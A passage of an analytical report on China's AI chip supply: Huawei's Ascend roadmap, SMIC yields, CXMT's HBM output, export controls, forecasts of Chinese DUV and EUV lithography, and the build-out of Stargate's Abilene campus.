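| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

About two thirds of these chips have memory that could come from China, but only a sixth have Chinese HBM. The difference matters because the 950PR's slower memory makes it a specialised chip, which Huawei designed for recommendation systems and for processing prompts. Huawei sells the 950DT for training models and writing answers, which both move far more data in and out of memory.

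### The Ascend roadmap

In September 2025, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen set out the company's chip plans for the next three years. In the speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) promised the 950PR for early 2026, the 950DT for the end of 2026, the 960 for the end of 2027 and the 970 for the end of 2028, with computing power doubling in each generation. Xu also said that mainland China would lag in chipmaking processes for a relatively long time, so Huawei would make up for weaker chips by connecting thousands of them into one system.

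A year later Huawei brought the 960's launch forward. It now plans to launch the training version, the 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). That puts the 960DT three quarters ahead of the original plan. Peddie notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) that Huawei admitted at the same event that supply can't keep up.

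The 960DT should perform 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, almost exactly as many as an H100. It will have 288 GB of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), a Russian report, compared with 80 GB on the standard H100. If Huawei keeps to its schedule, a fair answer to Barnett and Scher's question about when China could make a chip comparable to the H100 is four to five years after Nvidia.

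There are two reasons for caution. First, Huawei's chips tend to perform worse in use than their specifications suggest. The 910C has about 80% of an H100's rated speed, but McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers got only 60% of an H100's performance from it. Second, a launch can come long before volume production. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, says only that the 960DT should be "ready" in that quarter.

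### Printing small circuits with older machines

A DUV machine can print lines about 80 nm apart in a single exposure. The finest wires in a 7 nm process are only about 40 nm apart, so a fab prints half of them, etches them into the wafer, and prints the other half in the gaps. This is called multiple patterning. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips this way, so it was no surprise that SMIC could too. At 5 nm, some layers need three or four passes with DUV. By then TSMC had switched to EUV machines, which can print most of these layers in one pass.

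Every extra pass takes up machine time and adds steps that can go wrong. If a process has 30 extra steps and each ruins 1% of the chips, about 26% of the chips are lost. Each pass must also line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres. American Affairs reports that SMIC has come under pressure to use its DUV machines beyond what they were designed for, often with low and inconsistent yields.

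SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit about 20% more transistors in the same area, and TSMC to keep its twofold lead until 2030, since Chinese EUV machines probably won't be in use before then.

### Yield on large chips

Small defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so a large chip is more likely to catch one. A common approximation is:

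*Yield = e^(−defects per mm² × chip area in mm²)*

Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 mm². If 70% of these chips work, only 12% would work if the same process were used to make chips of 800 mm², about the size of the H100's processor.

This probably explains why the 950 is less powerful than its predecessor, the 910C, which McGuire takes as a sign that SMIC is struggling. The 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² and the 950 has two of about 400 mm². At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, 18% of the larger dies would work and 35% of the smaller ones. Ignoring waste at the edges, one wafer would then give about nine 910Cs or 31 950s, and the 950s would have about twice the total computing power. A weaker chip was therefore a sensible choice for Huawei, which had to move its production from TSMC to SMIC.

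TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to see how they were made, found in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) that N+3 works for a phone processor, but it expected yields on much larger AI chips to be too low. The 950 already joins smaller dies with advanced packaging, and TechInsights' more hopeful *The $100 Billion Question* (May 2026) argued that this approach could reach reasonable yields and large volumes.

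### How many wafers SMIC can process

SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have capacity for nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025. At 31 chips per wafer, making all the 950s in the table would take about 35,000 wafers, less than one month of that capacity. Even if only one die in ten worked, it would take about two and a half months.

Huawei can't use all of SMIC's wafers for AI chips. It needs many of them for phones, and *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) reports that many other companies want the rest. For the smaller companies, wafers may well be the main problem. Huawei is also building its own fabs, which could match SMIC's capacity during 2026, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. For Huawei's AI chips, memory seems to be a tighter limit than wafers.

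### Memory from CXMT

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest maker of DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. HBM is a stack of DRAM dies, so CXMT is the obvious company to make it. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month went to HBM at the end of 2025. They expect this to rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

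Most of this HBM still fails. Wang and colleagues assume that about 35% of its DRAM dies work and that 70% of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. If 70% of eight-layer stacks survive and each layer carries the same risk, only 59% of twelve-layer stacks would. The leading memory makers also have trouble with tall stacks, but they start with much better dies.

CXMT has little commercial reason to hurry with HBM. Memory is so scarce that ordinary DRAM currently earns it more, and a wafer yields over three times as many bits of ordinary DRAM as of HBM. The prospectus for CXMT's stock market listing doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect the government to push CXMT towards HBM anyway.

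CXMT's history is a useful guide to how long a newcomer needs. Like Rapidus, it started with somebody else's technology, and it still took nearly a decade to become a profitable producer of ordinary memory. It was founded in 2016, licensed patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, and hired engineers from Qimonda and other foreign companies. It made its first annual profit in 2025, after losses of about 37 billion yuan ($5 billion) that mostly state investors covered.

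### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI estimated how much computing power Huawei could produce if it used only Chinese HBM. It took the wafer estimates of Wang and colleagues, treated each as the rate reached at the end of the year, and allowed five months from the start of a wafer to the finished chip. These two adjustments cut the 2026 result by three quarters. Epoch AI assumed that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers buy more, and all the HBM made by XMC, a much smaller producer. It then calculated how many chips that memory could supply, converted them into H100-equivalents, and did the same for Nvidia.

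The difference between the two companies is the product of two ratios:

*Gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM*

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Total computing power | About 200-fold | About 100-fold |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71-fold | 32-fold |

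Huawei's memory supply improves a great deal in this forecast, but most of the benefit disappears because Nvidia gets much more computing power from each gigabyte. In 2028 Huawei makes about a million H100-equivalents and Nvidia nearly a hundred million. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read their memory. For running a model, bandwidth often matters more than raw computing power.

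The 2028 figures are uncertain, partly because Nvidia hasn't settled how much memory its next chips will have, but even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges the gap in computing power is more than 20-fold. Even if Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that China has 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei then makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, still less than Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

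Epoch AI made these estimates before Huawei moved the 960DT forward, but the new date may change them very little. The 950DTs that Huawei makes in 2026 probably have 96 GB of memory each, so one 960DT needs as much HBM as three of them but has the computing power of only two. As long as HBM is the limit, switching to the 960DT early would lower Huawei's total computing power. The 960DT also needs much faster HBM, and CXMT is still struggling to make older HBM reliably.

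At its 2026 production rate, Huawei would need six weeks to supply a cluster of about 100,000 H100-equivalents, like Grok 4's, or ten months if it used only the 950DTs with Chinese HBM. The largest training run of 2027 is expected to use a cluster of 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which Huawei would need two and a half years to supply at its 2028 production rate for chips with Chinese HBM.

### Why other forecasts differ

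McGuire reached similar percentages in December 2025 with a simpler method, taking published estimates of Huawei's chip production, assuming growth, and multiplying by each chip's speed. In the median case, Huawei makes a million chips in 2026 and two million in 2027, and their combined computing power falls relative to Nvidia's, from just under 3% to 1%. In an aggressive case with twice as many chips, the percentage falls from about 5% in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

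Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 chips for 2025 matches McGuire's aggressive case. So McGuire's median case for volume was too low, probably because Huawei had stockpiled more foreign parts than most published estimates allowed for. McGuire's conclusion still holds because Nvidia's output grew so fast.

Epoch AI's figures of 1% and "less than 4%" count different sets of chips. The "less than 4%" figure, for 2026, covers everything Huawei will make, including chips with stockpiled, smuggled or slower memory. The 1% figure covers only chips with Chinese HBM. It is the better guide to what China could keep making if foreign supplies stopped, though it is slightly too low because it excludes the 950PR, which Huawei could still make.

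The more optimistic forecasts are mostly based on the supply of processors. In ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, the analyst Dylan Patel argued that SMIC could supply millions of Ascends even at a yield of 20%. The wafer arithmetic above supports this. But Huawei doesn't have enough HBM for that many chips, and an Ascend has only about half the computing power of an H100 and an even smaller fraction of that of Nvidia's current chips.

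Forecasts in years also sound more favourable to China than forecasts in percentages. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) puts SMIC's process technology three to five years behind TSMC's and CXMT three to four years behind the leading memory makers. Epoch AI puts Huawei's chips three to four years behind Nvidia's. A four-year lag can coexist with a hundredfold gap in output when the leader's production roughly doubles every year and the follower is short of a key part.

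### When export controls take effect

Controls on chips and memory begin to constrain buyers within a year or two, once they have used up their stocks. The United States announced its ban on HBM in December 2024, and Patel says it had signalled the ban for nine months. Chinese companies used that time to buy about 13 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them went to Huawei. A 910C needs eight stacks, and about a fifth of the chips fail in packaging, so Huawei's share was enough for roughly a million 910Cs. The stock should run out in 2026, up to two years after the ban.

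Huawei's stock of TSMC processors lasted about as long. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in late 2024, and in September 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei would run out within nine months, according to The Decoder.

Controls on tools take much longer to have an effect. ASML has never been allowed to ship an EUV machine to China, but SMIC still reached 7 nm in 2023. The lack of EUV became a serious handicap only when TSMC moved on to processes that are hard to copy with DUV machines, and Epoch AI expects it to hold SMIC back until at least 2030. A fab can also run its existing machines for decades if it can get spare parts. Even after a complete ban on new machines, output would keep growing for a while as the fab installed and tuned those that had just arrived, which took about two years at TSMC's first Arizona fab. Patel complained in 2025 that American companies were still selling advanced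 equipment to both SMIC and CXMT.

This makes the controls easy to misjudge. Someone assessing the tool controls in 2023 would have seen a new 7 nm chip and concluded that the controls had failed.

Lifting a chip control also takes effect quickly. In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which has the same computing power as an H100 and more memory. McGuire calculated that three million H200s sold to China in 2026 would be more than three times Huawei's output for the year, and more than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

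### Do controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that export controls help China's chip industry, which they are meant to hold back. A Chinese company that could freely buy Nvidia's chips would have little reason to buy Huawei's. AsiaOne says the controls helped Huawei become a prominent supplier, and Ma writes that they have made China's drive for its own supply chain more urgent.

The argument is probably strongest for software. Nvidia's programming tools are good partly because AI labs have spent years finding faults in them. Export controls push Chinese labs onto Ascend chips, so Huawei now gets some of the same help, which it needs. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to assist, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

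Defenders of the controls reply that China would have done this anyway. It set up a national chip fund in 2014 and CXMT two years later, well before the United States blacklisted Huawei. They also point to the gap between the best American and Chinese AI chips, which McGuire expects to widen from fivefold in 2025 to seventeenfold in 2027. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the controls are helping China catch up. The controls may well have led China to spend more on chips and get less for the money.

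The effect also depends on which products the controls cover. A ban on finished chips gives Huawei a protected market, while controls on chipmaking tools and HBM limit how much of that market it can supply. Banning the chips but selling the tools would help Huawei most. On the evidence so far, the full set of controls has slowed China down and will probably continue to until about 2030.

It is harder to predict what happens after that, because the controls have also pushed Huawei towards methods they don't cover well. Its main long-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of processor circuits on top of another to fit in more transistors without having to print them smaller. China can still buy most of the machines that bond the layers together. Huawei began with a phone chip in 2026, plans the first stacked Ascend for 2030, and hopes to match the density of a 1.4 nm process in 2031.

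Stacking makes the yield problem worse, since both layers have to work. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone chips would work, but only one or two in a hundred two-layer stacks of 800 mm² dies would. Nvidia is expected to start stacking its processors in 2028, using a 1.6 nm process.

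## When China could build its own lithography machines

SMIC prints its most advanced chips with immersion DUV machines from ASML, and foreign governments decide how many more it can buy. China could escape that limit by building its own machines. The most detailed public forecast of when it could do so is *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026), by the research group AI Futures Project and the publication The Substrate. It estimates that in the mid-2030s China could build DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips at commercial scale, and that EUV machines would follow in the late 2030s or later.

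A month later, news broke that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun producing immersion DUV machines. This brings the DUV date forward by only about a year under the forecast's method, but China may be moving faster than the method assumes.

### The two milestones

An immersion DUV machine shines light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres through a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer. The water focuses the light more tightly (Lee, 2026, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*), so the machine can print smaller patterns than one without water. An EUV machine uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Glass and air absorb this light, so the machine has to use mirrors and operate in a vacuum. It makes the light by firing a laser at droplets of tin. TrendForce (2025) estimates that the light source, the optics, the photomask (which carries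 the pattern to print) and the vacuum environment each took around ten years to get close to volume production.

The AI Futures Project forecasts two events:

- Chinese DUV machines capable of 7 nm production enter large-scale commercial use.
- Chinese EUV machines capable of 5 nm and more advanced production enter large-scale commercial use.

Prototypes and batches of test chips do not count. The first event would let China make many more AI chips of roughly its present quality, and the second would let it make better ones in large numbers. Looser terms such as "pre-commercial" can fit almost any date. That term arguably described ASML's EUV machines for 13 years, from 2006 to 2019.

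### The arithmetic

The AI Futures Project uses two methods, and both assume that China will need as long as ASML and its customers did. The industry-level method takes the year China began work on a technology and adds the time the world's chip industry took to get from its first work on that technology to commercial production. The product-level method matches China's best machine to an old ASML model and adds the time between that model and the milestone.

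The industry-level count for DUV starts in either 1988, when Nikon delivered the first DUV machine for research, or 1991, when ASML shipped its first. It ends in 2018, when TSMC began 7 nm production. China's count starts in either 2002, when the state-backed toolmaker Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was founded, or 2011, when SMEE had its first DUV machine.

EUV lithography took 23 years to develop, counting from 1997, when a research consortium called EUV LLC formed, to 2020, when TSMC began making 5 nm chips with ASML's machines. China's effort began either in 2015, when a government plan made EUV a goal, or in 2021, when Huawei and several new toolmakers began serious work on it.

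The product-level method starts from two Chinese machines that existed in 2025. SMIC was testing one of them, a 28 nm immersion DUV machine made by the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng. The AI Futures Project matches it to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML launched the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips, eight years later, and TSMC began 7 nm production 11 years after 2007. The other machine is an EUV prototype, which the AI Futures Project matches to demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008.

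| Milestone | Method | China's start | Years added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm DUV | Industry, early | 2002 | 30 (1988–2018) | 2032 |
| 7 nm DUV | Industry, late | 2011 | 27 (1991–2018) | 2038 |
| 7 nm DUV | Product, early | 2025 | 8 (2007–2015) | 2033 |
| 7 nm DUV | Product, late | 2025 | 11 (2007–2018) | 2036 |
| 5 nm EUV | Industry, early | 2015 | 23 (1997–2020) | 2038 |
| 5 nm EUV | Industry, late | 2021 | 23 (1997–2020) | 2044 |
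| 5 nm EUV | Product, early | 2025 | 12 (2008–2020) | 2037 |
| 5 nm EUV | Product, late | 2025 | 14 (2006–2020) | 2039 |

The midpoints for DUV are 2035 by the first method and between 2034 and 2035 by the second. For EUV they are 2041 and 2038.

### One company's history

These base rates depend almost entirely on ASML, which had 98.7% of the immersion DUV market in 2024 and is the only company that has sold a commercial EUV machine. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this and treats its dates as a starting point for further adjustment.

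The ranges in the table therefore show how far the answer moves when the start and end dates change. They aren't margins of error, because they don't account for how much faster or slower than ASML a second company might be. The product-level range for EUV is only two years wide, even though the event is more than ten years away.

Basing the forecast on ASML's history could make it too optimistic, because ASML succeeded. Canon and Nikon were also established lithography companies, but they failed to commercialise EUV. Using ASML's history alone leaves out the possibility that China never succeeds.

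It could also make the forecast too pessimistic, especially for DUV. ASML's 7 nm-capable machine was ready in 2015, and some of the wait until 2018 was for the rest of TSMC's process to be ready. SMIC already has a 7 nm process that runs on ASML machines, so a Chinese machine only has to take over steps that SMIC knows how to do. The eight-year figure is therefore probably a better guide than the 11-year one.

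The industry-level dates for DUV look weakest because they count from milestones at SMEE, which built a more advanced dry DUV prototype in 2011 but never managed to sell it commercially. The leading machine came from a different company, Yuliangsheng, which was apparently founded only in 2022. If that machine does match ASML's 2007 level, Yuliangsheng took three years to reach a point that ASML reached 16 years after its first DUV machine. This comparison is too favourable to Yuliangsheng, which had foreign parts and former Huawei engineers, but counting from SMEE's milestones in 2002 or 2011 is of little use for judging how fast Yuliangsheng worked.

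### What could speed China up

China knows which approach to EUV works, so it can skip early mistakes such as ASML's use of liquid xenon as the fuel for its light source before it turned to tin. This matters more for the industry-level dates than for the product-level ones, because the product-level count starts from a machine that already produces EUV light, after China has avoided those mistakes.

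Hired engineers have probably helped more. People in the Chinese EUV project said their prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. SMIC became a serious chipmaker after Liang Mong Song, a veteran of TSMC and Samsung, arrived with a team of engineers. Such engineers bring tacit knowledge, which Rapidus has struggled to get from a licence. Chinese hackers have also broken into ASML several times, but stolen files are less useful without people who know how to apply them.

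Second-hand ASML parts let engineers work on the whole machine while Chinese suppliers are still learning to make its components. But the stock of these parts is limited and nobody is making more for China, so they can't support large-scale production.

China's main chip fund has about $48 billion to invest in its current phase, and lithography is an explicit target. Money can pay for several approaches at once, including less conventional ones such as a Tsinghua-linked team's plan to make EUV light with a particle accelerator. But it can do less to speed up work that has to happen in sequence, such as running wafers, finding a fault, changing the machine and running more wafers.

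AI may be the most important factor missing from the base rates. EUV machines depend on millions of lines of code, and AI coding agents can already help write it. Better simulations could replace some physical experiments, and automated laboratories could run the rest faster. ASML had none of this in the 2010s, and a forecast to 2037 or 2044 covers many more years of AI progress. The AI Futures Project doesn't estimate the size of this effect.

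### What could slow it down

ASML built its EUV machines with suppliers that already led the world, such as Zeiss in optics and Trumpf in lasers. Many Chinese suppliers grew out of university laboratories and have little experience with commercial production, and one weak part can delay the whole machine.

Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating in which the pattern is formed, is one such gap. According to the AI Futures Project, Chinese producers supply less than 1% of the photoresist for the main kinds of DUV lithography and have barely begun research on photoresist for EUV. A fab that used Chinese lithography machines and Japanese photoresist would still be exposed to export controls.

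Chinese fabs have also been reluctant to use Chinese lithography machines. A toolmaker needs thousands of wafers from a working fab to find a machine's faults, but a fab that tests an unproven machine on its production line loses chips it could have sold. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no manufacturer had dared to use one. Investment from TSMC, Intel and Samsung helped ASML get through more than a decade of costly development.

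That has begun to change. Huawei now finances suppliers of lithography parts and helps get their machines into fabs (Stanciuc 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, describes Huawei as the project manager of the DUV effort. Huawei also tests the machines on its own production lines, so one company now has reasons to bear both the toolmaker's costs and the fab's losses.

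### The machines from Aishengna

In late July 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and about 20 for 2027. Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Two state-owned shareholders set it up in 2023 with seven billion yuan (about $1 billion), and it has since taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The intended buyers are the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had delivered the first five machines.

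A later Financial Times report gave a higher figure of 12 machines from Yuliangsheng by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share staff and an address, so the two figures probably count some of the same machines.

Aishengna's first deliveries do not refute the forecast made barely a month earlier, though some of the press took them that way. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, contrasted the two. The forecast was about 7 nm chips in large-scale commercial production, and Aishengna has only begun to make machines. Chipmakers are still trying them out on simpler chips, and SMIC still relies on ASML for its production. TrendForce reported that new DUV machines usually need at least a year of adjustment before they are stable enough for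 production, which would mean the second half of 2027 for the first five.

The AI Futures Project had also allowed for such a machine. It expected it to resemble ASML's NXT:1950i, a 2009 model, and noted that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production in 2027. The July news was surprising because production had started a year early.

Redoing the product-level sum with this news gives 2032 to 2035, against 2033 to 2036 in the original. Chinese media compare the new machine to the NXT:1950i, according to All About Industries' *China plans delivery of five own DUV lithography machines this year*. ASML took six years to get from that model to the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC's 7 nm production came nine years after the NXT:1950i, so the new range adds six and nine years to 2026. It uses the AI Futures Project's method but is not the project's own figure, and it relies on a flattering comparison that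 nobody outside China has checked.

The two ASML models can print equally fine lines in a single exposure. The later model improved mainly on speed and overlay, which is how accurately the machine lines up each pattern with the one below. Fairly poor overlay is tolerable for a 28 nm chip but not for multiple patterning at 7 nm. JP Morgan's analysts wrote in July that high-volume manufacturing depends on yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs.

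The recalculation still assumes that China moves at ASML's speed. On the matches above, China went from ASML's 2007 level in 2025 to its 2009 level in 2026, which is twice that speed. Two rough matches a year apart are weak evidence of a trend, but the dates are very sensitive to it:

| China's speed compared with ASML's | 7 nm DUV, from 2026 | 5 nm EUV, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2032–2035 | 2037–2039 |
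| One and a half times | 2030–2032 | 2033–2034 |
| Twice | 2029–2031 | 2031–2032 |

Twenty Chinese machines a year would add a lot of advanced chipmaking capacity if they worked well, so their quality matters more than their number. If each machine exposed 100 wafers an hour and ran 70% of the time, and a 7 nm wafer needed 40 immersion exposures, one machine could handle about 1,250 wafers a month and 20 could handle 25,000. That is half of the advanced capacity that SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have in 2025. Twenty is still a small number compared with the 130 or so machines that ASML makes each year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), or the 180 or so DUV machines of all kinds that China imported between 2021 and 2024.

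It may be hard to build even 20 machines a year without foreign parts. Yuliangsheng's machine reportedly uses projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Industry sources told the Financial Times that such lenses might be available second-hand in China. Two foreign companies, Japan's Gigaphoton and ASML's subsidiary Cymer, dominate the market for DUV light sources. Huawei has invested in Chinese suppliers of both parts.

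If SMIC sold large numbers of 7 nm chips made mainly on Chinese machines before about 2030, that would be clear evidence against the forecast. Further announcements of new machines would be much weaker evidence.

### The EUV prototype

In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV lithography machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Former ASML engineers worked on it under false names, using parts from older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor. A team of about 100 recent graduates takes components apart to learn how to copy them, and earns bonuses for putting them back together.

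China's prototype EUV machine already produces EUV light. But even if it makes working chips by 2028, the official target, commercial production could be many years away, as it was for ASML after its first demonstration machines.

Reports since then do not show commercial EUV getting much closer. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented an EUV light source that it says has 90% Chinese parts. The source produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's first volume-production EUV machine, shipped in 2017, had a source of about 250 watts, so each exposure at 15 watts would take about 17 times as long. The light source is also only one part of an EUV machine.

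That same month Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, said China still depends on DUV while domestic teams work on EUV, according to *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026).

Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that China may also make such announcements to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless. Ahn said that China made a stir with a DUV machine a few years ago, but Ahn had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Secrecy could also hide progress, however. Reuters learned of the prototype only months after its completion.

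### Rival forecasts

| Forecaster | DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 7 nm in large-scale commercial use, 2032–2038 | 5 nm in large-scale commercial use, 2037–2044 |
| UBS | High-volume production, 2028–2031 | Unlikely before 2036 |
| Dylan Patel | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | "Pre-commercial" machines by 2030 |
| Head of Zeiss's chip business | – | About 2041 |
| Ahn Jin-ho | – | High-volume machines unlikely before 2036 |

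Much of the disagreement comes from forecasts using different milestones. The bank UBS expects high-volume production of immersion DUV within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). UBS's estimate isn't specifically about 7 nm, so it can be much earlier than the AI Futures Project's dates without contradicting them. For example, Chinese machines could be making 28 nm chips in volume by 2029 and 7 nm chips in volume only in 2033.

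Patel's prediction for EUV is also compatible with the AI Futures Project's. On a generous reading, the Shenzhen prototype already counts as pre-commercial. The two may disagree about DUV, since a fully Chinese machine would need Chinese lenses and light sources by 2030. But Patel's prediction doesn't specify 7 nm chips at commercial scale either.

Forecasters mostly agree on EUV, but their dates are not independent, because several rely on ASML's history. If that history is a poor guide, those forecasts will be wrong together. UBS studied Chinese patents on light sources and lasers, and judged that China was about where ASML had been in 2004, 15 years before ASML's machines went into mass production. Patents are an uncertain measure of progress, because companies may file them to satisfy a government target. According to 凤凰网's Chinese report *对华禁售EUV光刻机 美欧成最大输家* (2026), the head of Zeiss's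 semiconductor business also gave 15 years, and admitted that outsiders can't easily judge how far the Chinese teams have got.

A group of prominent Chinese academics and chip executives proposed that the five-year plan running to 2030 aim for stable production at 28 nm and 14 nm with Chinese equipment, but only trial operation of a fully Chinese 7 nm line. This DUV goal is close to the early end of the AI Futures Project's range. If China meets it, commercial production at 7 nm would follow in the early 2030s. That seems the best estimate for DUV, given how quickly Yuliangsheng has moved. For EUV, the mid-to-late 2030s seem more likely than the 2040s, mainly because AI may help.

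### A ban on sales and servicing

The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, could affect these dates. The Netherlands now controls exports of ASML's immersion machines, but some Chinese fabs can still import the NXT:1980Di. The bill would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. As introduced, it would also restrict servicing and technical support at every fab run by SMIC, Huawei, CXMT, Hua Hong or the memory maker YMTC, according to the Office of Rep. Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*.

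The bill would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, after which Washington would extend its own rules to foreign companies' exports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. A House committee approved it on 22 April, but neither chamber had held a floor vote by 22 July, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* (2026). If it doesn't become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

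Like earlier controls on tools, the sales ban would probably take effect slowly. CXMT and YMTC have reportedly bought enough ASML machines to keep expanding for the next few years, according to Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative*. A ban on servicing could hurt Chinese chipmakers much sooner. If ASML stopped servicing SMIC's machines in 2027 and Chinese replacements couldn't make 7 nm chips until 2032, SMIC would have to maintain its ASML machines itself for five years.

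The ban would also give Chinese fabs a much stronger reason to use Chinese machines. Lin argues that existing restrictions push fabs to work more closely with domestic suppliers, who learn from the experience. A complete ban might therefore reduce China's chip output for several years but end its reliance on ASML sooner.

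## Building and powering Stargate's gigawatt campus in Abilene

American AI companies can buy the chips that Huawei struggles to make, but they also need buildings with enough electricity to run them. In January 2025 OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and the investment company MGX announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on such sites. Work on the first, in Abilene, Texas, had already begun. The campus went from bare land to a first working building in 16 months, and probably to a gigawatt in about 29 months.

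Those times leave out more than two years of earlier work on the land and the grid connection. A buyer who started without either would probably need three years or more.

### From bare land to a gigawatt

Lancium, an energy company, owns the land and the electrical equipment. Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency miner, builds the data centres. Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. The City of Abilene annexed more than 800 acres for Lancium in 2021, according to Baxtel's *Lancium*, and approved tax breaks that December.

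The contractor Mortenson began building a 200-megawatt substation at the Abilene site in May 2022, according to its *Abilene Data Center Development*. A substation's transformers lower the voltage of a transmission line to a level the site can use.

Land clearing for the first two buildings began on 31 May 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, or in June, according to Crusoe (2025). The megawatts in the table are Epoch AI's estimates of the running total for the computers alone.

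| Date | Buildings | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | – | Work starts on 200 MW substation |
| May–June 2024 | Land clearing starts | – |
| December 2024 | First shell complete | Work starts on gas plant |
| March–April 2025 | Work starts on Buildings 3–8 | Work starts on 1 GW substation |
| June 2025 | First racks arrive | – |
| September 2025 | Building 1 operational (103 MW) | – |
| December 2025 | Building 2 operational (206 MW) | First transformer live at 1 GW substation |
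| January 2026 | – | 360 MW gas plant complete |
| March 2026 | – | 1 GW substation fully live |
| May 2026 | Buildings 3–4 operational (412 MW) | – |
| September 2026 | Buildings 5–6 operational (618 MW) | – |
| November 2026 (estimate) | Buildings 7–8 operational (824 MW) | – |

Cooling and other equipment bring the finished campus to 1.2 gigawatts, or about 150 megawatts per building. Six buildings therefore need about 0.9 gigawatts, and the seventh takes the campus past one gigawatt.

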